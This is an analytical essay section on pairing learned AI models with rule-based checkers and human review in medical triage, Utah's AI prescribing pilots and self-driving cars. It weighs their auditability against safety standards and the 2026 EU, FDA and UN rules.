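In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when people use language models for medical advice. They gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked what care the patient needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used their usual methods, mostly web searches. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

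| | Share naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Models in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participants' final answers after using a model | under 34.5% |

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In nine of those, the participant never mentioned any further symptoms, so a warning-sign rule that read the whole conversation would have had no more information than the model did. In their replies, the models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking the right one.

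The gap was smaller for urgency, which matters more for triage. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while participants who used them chose it less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Small differences in wording could change the advice participants received. Two participants sent very similar messages about the headache of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

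NHS Pathways asks callers about symptoms they might never think to mention, such as a sore jaw. The fixed order of questions may therefore protect patients as much as the rules that use the answers to decide whether to send an ambulance. Callers can still misjudge their main symptom or misunderstand a question. If a product takes calls by voice, its speech recogniser may also drop or invent words.

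The models in the study date from 2024, and current ones know more medicine, but better knowledge wouldn't by itself have made participants describe their symptoms fully. Bean and colleagues also ran the test with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their scores predicted real people's scores poorly. A company that tests only with simulated patients could therefore easily miss this weakness.

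### Models that interview the patient

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language-model system for conversations with patients. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) describes a version that takes a patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. A separate language-model component checks every reply before the patient sees it, and can have it rewritten up to three times if it contains a diagnosis or a recommendation. A physician later reviews the case, edits the proposed message and decides whether to send it.

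A test of AMIE used 60 scenarios with trained actors as patients and put human clinicians under the same restrictions, including the limit on giving advice. AMIE kept to that limit in 90.0% of consultations, close to the 91.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and well above the 71.7% for early-career doctors. The checker that screens for advice is itself a learned component, and advice still got through in about six of the 60 consultations.

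The limit applies to what AMIE tells patients, but whether it notices an emergency depends on what it asks. For each scenario, examiners had listed ten warning signs that a good interview should cover. AMIE covered 64.2% of them, against 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. A fixed list would cover all ten, but the examiners wrote theirs knowing each patient's condition. A list for patients whose condition is unknown has to be much longer, which is why NHS Pathways narrows the questions by main symptom.

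AMIE's limit on giving medical advice could also delay urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues count any referral tailored to the patient as medical advice. Read literally, this would stop AMIE from telling a patient to go to hospital now, even though the physician may not open the case for hours. A real product would need a rule that lets emergency advice through immediately.

Physician review is a useful but imperfect check. Physicians commonly added more urgent follow-up, which suggests that they caught some under-triage. But independent raters judged that the physicians' edits made AMIE's diagnoses worse in 21.7% of scenarios. Reviewing a case took about 40% less time than physicians had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study.

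AMIE has since talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults used it up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. A physician watched each conversation live and had instructions to stop it in four situations, such as a risk of harm or serious distress. No physician had to stop a conversation, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%.

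This study can't show whether AMIE catches emergencies, because clinic staff had already established that none of the patients needed emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients and mental-health complaints. Having people triage patients before they reach the model is a sensible design, and it may explain much of why nothing went wrong.

### Both errors side by side

Neither AMIE study included a rule-based system. An older comparison, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, did put conventional symptom checkers and language models on the same cases, those of 37 patients in an emergency department. It judged each system's advice against the assessments of three physicians:

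| System | Unsafe advice | Too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (symptom checker) | 5 (14%) | 9 (24%) |
| WebMD (symptom checker) | 7 (19%) | 4 (11%) |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 8 (22%) | 1 (3%) |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 15 (41%) | 0 |

ChatGPT 4.0 agreed with the physicians most often, in 28 cases to Ada's 23, but Ada was the safest. Ada gave unsafe advice in 5 cases and overcautious advice in 9, while ChatGPT 4.0 gave unsafe advice in 8 and overcautious advice in 1. Ada therefore does less total harm if unsafe advice is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as overcautious advice, and a missed emergency is surely much worse than that.

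With so few patients, a difference of three unsafe cases could easily be due to chance, and both ChatGPT models are long out of date. Still, Ada had the fewest unsafe cases and the most overcautious ones, so part of its safety may come from sending more people to urgent care, which any system can do.

### Sending every doubtful case to hospital

A designer worried about under-triage can add a rule that sends every doubtful patient to the emergency department. In the Mount Sinai study, when physicians considered either an emergency visit or an appointment within 48 hours acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the appointment 72.7% of the time. The rule would therefore send 727 more of every 1,000 such patients to the emergency department.

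How many emergencies this catches depends on how many of the doubtful patients really have one. The next table assumes that the model can't tell at all which ones they are:

| Real emergencies among 1,000 doubtful patients | Missed without the rule | Extra hospital visits with the rule | Needless visits per emergency caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 145 | 727 | 4 |
| 50 | 36 | 727 | 19 |
| 5 | 4 | 727 | 199 |

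In the middle row, the rule reduces total harm only if a needless visit does less than a nineteenth of the harm of a missed emergency. For a single patient, that is almost certainly true. But if a regional service has 1,000 doubtful callers a day, 727 extra visits would fill more than two emergency departments that each treat 300 patients a day. Heart attack patients arriving by ambulance would then compete for staff with hundreds of people who have indigestion. Each needless visit does more harm when there are many others, as did each robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic light.

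Having a clinician call the patient back is a milder fallback, similar to Module 2 of NHS Pathways. Suppose that clinicians recognise 45 of the 50 emergencies and needlessly send in 15% of the other 950 patients. About 190 people go to hospital, fewer than the 273 the model would have sent, and only 5 emergencies are missed. At ten minutes a call, calling all 1,000 patients takes 21 clinicians working eight hours without a break. During a flu wave there could be more calls than they can handle, and the service would need another rule for patients who can't wait.

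### Utah's short list

Utah is testing AI where a mistake does less harm. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI writes first prescriptions for acne. The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. Patients who need other kinds of medicine, or whose acne doesn't improve, go to a clinician (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

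The drug list works like the covering grammars that stop a speech program from reading centimetres as kilometres. However badly the model misjudges a face, it can't prescribe a drug that isn't on the list, though the list doesn't help when the model mistakes another skin problem for acne. Triage has no equivalent, because a list of four levels of care doesn't limit the harm if one of them is "stay at home" and the model chooses it for a patient having a heart attack.

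Oversight loosens in three stages, which the company described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

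To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These requirements are sensible, but small samples make the first two easier to meet than they sound. An AI that agrees with physicians on 90% of patients overall would still have about a 6% chance of agreeing on at least 95 out of 100. Having no serious adverse events in 500 patients is compatible with a true rate of 0.6%.

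The last stage would detect rare errors slowly. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 5 are wrong, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. Side effects would bring some errors to a physician's attention, but a prescription for an ineffective cream might go unnoticed.

The state's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for twelve months and doesn't endorse the product. It also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, which gives the company a financial reason to keep checking after the rules allow it to check less.

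An earlier pilot in Utah was more contentious. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic's AI has been allowed to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients as they came in and the next 1,000 afterwards (Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). In April, the state's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend the pilot (Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The state responded by defending the safeguards and said it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight (Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026)). Board members then helped develop the acne pilot.

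Doctronic's AI can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, while Nolla's makes the initial choice. But Doctronic's list is much longer and includes drugs whose dose or suitability can change as an illness does. If a patient's blood pressure has fallen since the last prescription, a rule that checks only whether the drug is on the list would still approve the renewal.

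## Does a rule-based part make the product easier to audit?

Physicians in Utah audit the acne AI by reading a sample of its prescriptions and judging whether each one was right. From this the state can learn how often the product errs, but not why it chose a particular cream for a particular face. People who expect hand-written rules to make a product auditable may have any of three things in mind:

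- Explaining one decision. A patient or a judge asks why the product did this, in this case.
- Verifying a limit. A regulator asks whether the product can ever do a certain thing, whatever its input.
- Finding a cause. After an accident, an investigator asks which part went wrong and what change would have prevented it.

A product can do well on one of these and badly on the others. An auditor can tell from Nolla's drug list which drugs are off limits to the AI, but not why it picked one permitted cream over another.

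### One refused plan and one accepted plan

A hypothetical car has a checker that applies Mobileye's rule for following distance and writes a log entry for every plan. The car and the one in front are both travelling at 20 m/s, so with the usual parameter values the rule requires a gap of 43.2 metres.

| Log entry | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gap | 38.0 m | 50.0 m |
| Required gap | 43.2 m | 43.2 m |
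| Margin | −5.2 m | +6.8 m |
| Result | Rejected | Accepted |
| Action | Brake at 4 m/s² | Carry out the plan |

An auditor can check the refusal of plan A with a pocket calculator. The auditor can also work out that the checker would have accepted the plan with a gap of 43.2 metres, or with the same gap at a speed of 19.1 m/s. One failed rule fully explains a refusal, and the checker records which rule failed.

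Acceptance means only that the plan broke none of the listed rules. With a gap of 50 metres, the rule accepts any speed up to 21.1 m/s, so it doesn't explain why the car drove at 20 m/s rather than 12. The learned model set that speed, and the log doesn't record why.

The entry for plan B may also be wrong. If the perception software overstated the gap, the entry looks the same as it would if the gap had been 50 metres. A wrong measurement can also lead to a refusal, but then the car brakes for no visible reason and somebody is likely to investigate. Nobody has much reason to investigate an acceptance until there has been a crash.

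The checker accepts nearly every plan. If it judges ten plans a second and rejects one in 10,000, an hour of driving produces 36,000 log entries, of which only three or four are rejections.

A rule's clear reason can also mislead an auditor. When Noora's model put a baby's breathing trouble on the mother's symptom list, the rules raised an emergency for breathlessness. An auditor who read only the rule and its input would not have noticed the mistake.

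Engineers can make acceptances more useful by storing the checker's inputs along with its verdicts. The inputs are a few numbers, so at 200 bytes an entry, an hour of driving needs about 7 megabytes, whereas no company can keep all its camera images. Later entries may then contradict earlier ones and reveal an error. For example, if both cars hold 20 m/s but the reported gap goes from 50 metres to 41 within a second, at least one of the readings was wrong.

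### Limits that hold for every input

Small rules help most with verifying limits, because someone can often check every case. A passport's check digit uses three weights, and a model can misread each of ten digits as any of nine others, so a short program can try all 270 combinations. A learned component has far too many possible inputs for that, so an auditor can only test a sample.

An auditor can't check every possible input to a larger rulebook. Noora's model can output any combination of 184 symptoms, which gives more than 10⁵⁵ possible lists. But the auditor can still establish some limits from the form of the rules. If each of the 231 rules can raise an emergency and none can cancel one, adding a symptom to the list can never turn an emergency into a routine case. The auditor can confirm this by reading each rule once.

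Nobody can tell by inspecting a language model whether adding information to a message will change the model's response. Adding normal laboratory results to a message made ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappear.

Verifying a limit doesn't show that everything the product does within it is safe. openpilot's steering limits stop the car from moving sideways faster than the driver can react, but the car can still steer gently into a ditch if the driver doesn't react at all. The rule also applies the limit only to the inputs it receives, as the entry for plan B illustrates.

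Hand-written code can also be too long to check. Apollo's code is far too long for anyone to try every case, and its automatic tests didn't run most of the branches. An auditor therefore can't tell much from the label "rule-based" and needs to know how long the rules are and what they take as input.

### GM's concession and Waymo's answer

GM has some credibility on the limits of guardrails because it builds them around a learned driving model. In March 2026, GM's Agarwal compared four designs. Agarwal describes modular systems as fairly simple to validate, because engineers can test each module separately, and pure end-to-end systems as hard to inspect and validate. Putting physics and the rules of the road around an end-to-end model makes it safer, Agarwal writes, but introspection, validation and safety assurance "remain difficult". The guardrails also don't reduce the amount of data the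 model needs.

GM's own design, the fourth, adds readable outputs such as the tracks of other road users. Agarwal expects these to make the car's behaviour explainable to engineers and regulators. But the part that generates the trajectory receives both these outputs and the network's internal features. The car may slow down because of something in the features even if the tracks contain no pedestrian, and a pedestrian who is in the tracks may have little effect on the trajectory. The tracks therefore show an auditor what the network was able to report, but not necessarily what caused the car's behaviour. Engineers could test this by deleting a pedestrian from the tracks and seeing whether the plan changes.

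Waymo argues that nobody can build trust with a black box and calls its separate validation layer "non-negotiable" for cars that drive without a human. It wants assurance that the car stays within certain limits, whatever its driving model proposes. GM says such limits don't help engineers understand or validate the model. Both can be right, since the two companies are mostly talking about different kinds of audit. But because Waymo's layer is itself AI-based, outsiders have to trust the company's testing.

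Waymo also doesn't want to return to the old modules, and says that a large collection of specialised modules becomes impossible to maintain. This directly challenges GM's claim that structure makes a system easier to debug. Neither company publishes figures on either point.

Waymo reviews its driving with another learned system, the Critic. It searches millions of road miles a week, and tens of billions in simulation, for anything from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, and leaves the hardest cases to engineers. People couldn't read logs on that scale. Waymo built the Critic so that the driving system wouldn't be grading "its own homework", but a critic that learned from the same data may overlook the same things.

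### How safety standards let a small part carry the burden

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers grade each safety requirement by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. The grades run from A to D, the strictest, and below A ordinary quality management is enough. It is hard to see how anyone could develop a large driving network to grade D, because the standard's methods rely on engineers being able to trace each requirement to a piece of the design.

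The standard allows a way around this. If two independent parts can each meet a requirement alone, engineers may divide the safety burden between them. One permitted split assigns grade D to one part and only ordinary quality management to the other. For the requirement that the car must not hit the vehicle ahead, a company could develop the network under quality management and assign grade D to a small checker that controls the brakes. This is close to Sha's argument for the Simplex architecture.

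The split is valid only if the company can show that the parts are independent. A fault in one must not make the other fail, as might happen if the network used too much time on a processor that the checker also needs. A single event must not disable both, so engineers have to check everything the parts share, such as power supplies, sensors, calibration data and sentences in the specification. If the company can't show independence, the strict grade applies to both parts and the split loses its advantage.

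Pitale and colleagues describe how adding a rule-based evaluator changes a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An end-to-end model typically appears as one box, and its failure alone causes the accident. With the evaluator, at least two things have to go wrong.

Suppose the network proposes a dangerous plan once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses one such plan in 1,000. Together they cause one accident in 10 million hours. Now suppose a loose connector blinds both parts once in a million hours, causing an accident each time. The accident rate is then eleven times as high, mostly because of a failure that an engineer who treated the parts as independent would have left out of the analysis.

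Pitale and colleagues also score failures from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three numbers. A planner that orders a physically impossible manoeuvre, such as a 90-degree turn at highway speed, scores 10 × 5 × 3 = 150, and a hand-written physics check suits that failure well. An imaginary obstacle, caused by storing the network's numbers less precisely to save computing power, scores 9 × 7 × 4 = 252. A physics check would not catch this failure, because braking for an imaginary obstacle is physically possible, so the design relies on a monitor that estimates the model's uncertainty. The scores are expert judgements, but they suggest that rules cover the failures that are easiest to write down, which are not always the ones that worry engineers most.

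ISO 26262 is also limited to parts that malfunction, and a network that fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog may be working as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. According to Pitale and colleagues, it requires safety analysis in every phase of development but offers only guidance on existing methods of analysis. They also find that none of these standards has specific provisions for foundation models, the large general models on which newer driving systems draw.

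### What investigators could and couldn't establish

Published accident reports are a reasonable way to test whether rules help investigators find a cause. After the Tempe crash, the National Transportation Safety Board could explain each hand-written decision: to discard past positions, to wait one second, and not to brake when braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber could then change each of them.

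The timeline records every change of label, but it doesn't show why the learned classifier took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Uber didn't need to know why to repair the fault, because the changing labels mattered much less once the software kept an object's history whatever its label. Engineers can sometimes make a rule tolerate a model's errors without understanding them, which may be more useful than explaining the errors.

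The Cruise accident is similar. Exponent could state which corrections would have prevented the car's second movement, because a written rule determined which of the two kinds of stop the car made. It is less clear whether the car could have avoided the first impact.

Investigators also need access, because a rule that the company keeps secret is as opaque to outsiders as a neural network. The published analysis of the Cruise accident has gaps, and Ramaswamy and colleagues couldn't tell whether a rule or a model had failed to show OpenAI's crisis banner.

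Agarwal claims that readable intermediate outputs give "clearer attribution when something goes wrong" and let teams work faster. A fair test would be to plant the same faults in a modular and an end-to-end driving system and measure how long engineers take to find them. Agarwal cites no such trial, and there may well be none.

The closest evidence is indirect. Zhong and colleagues could trace simulated crashes to openpilot's fusion rule because they could replace that rule without changing the rest of the system. But separate modules aren't always enough to find the cause of a crash, since most crashes in Look's comparison of planners remained unexplained.

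### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains detailed duties on logs, oversight and robustness for high-risk systems, but they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

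Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that retrains its model every month but keeps the same checker will want to know whether the retraining counts as a significant change.

The three articles that matter most here are:

- Logs. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including those that help to identify when it presents a risk.
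- Oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people in charge can interpret the system's output, override it and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". They must also stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.
- Backups. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It adds that redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, "may" be a way to achieve this, so a fallback is an option and not a duty.

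A checker's refusals make a convenient log of risky moments, but that log omits the errors the checker misses. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and its list has the same gap. It requires the log to include the input data that led to a match, but not the image of someone the system failed to recognise.

None of these articles requires a hand-written rule. The July regulation narrows the term "safety component" to AI systems that their providers intend to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes those that serve only convenience or performance. A learned checker would clearly count as a safety component, but the model it guards might not, depending on how the provider describes its purpose. Using hand-written rules doesn't guarantee that a system falls outside the Act, because the regulation's list of system types for certification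 bodies includes expert and knowledge-based systems.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless the software meets certain conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding FDA guidance document from January, explains these conditions. One is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends giving them a plain-language account of the method, its data and its test results, as well as any missing or corrupted inputs for the patient in question. It thinks clinicians will also benefit from seeing how the logic applied to that patient, such as which guideline criteria the patient's data matched, and a rule-based part can easily show this.

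Readable rules don't exempt software from FDA device oversight if the decision is urgent, because the agency expects that the clinician won't have time to review them. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a clinician to consider. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a device under the FDA's oversight. Software that advises patients or their carers directly, such as a triage product for the public, also meets the definition of a device, whether it uses a language model or a printed flow chart turned into code.

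The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. People may follow wrong advice, or they may fail to act because nothing prompted them to. A checker can encourage the second mistake, since a clinician may take the absence of an alert as approval.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They require audited safety management, proof that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, monitoring in service and onboard data storage. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, covers passenger and goods vehicles and some smaller ones, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing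 Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

The UN's approach centres on the safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The approach doesn't set a single performance figure to reach. A company with a small verified checker can make the argument more easily, but one with a purely learned system may still try.

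Under UN recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the data recorder would log when the system switches on or off, when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when a fallback takes over. It would also store motion and sensor data around events such as collisions. A draft correction from April, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require images from 7 seconds before such an event to 7 seconds after it. Negotiators amended the data-recording provisions again in June.

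A 14-second window of images would have covered the whole approach in Tempe, where the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. In San Francisco, the Cruise car came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after its impact, so the images would have ended while it was still dragging the woman, unless a second event had restarted the recording. The images would also not have revealed Uber's braking delay or that Cruise's software got the impact location wrong. Investigators found both in the software's records.

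American driving rules are at an earlier stage. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA submitted a paper to the UN working group. GlobalAutoRegs lists the paper with "potential chapters" on the safety case, data capture, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. These are topics for discussion, and no company has to comply with them.
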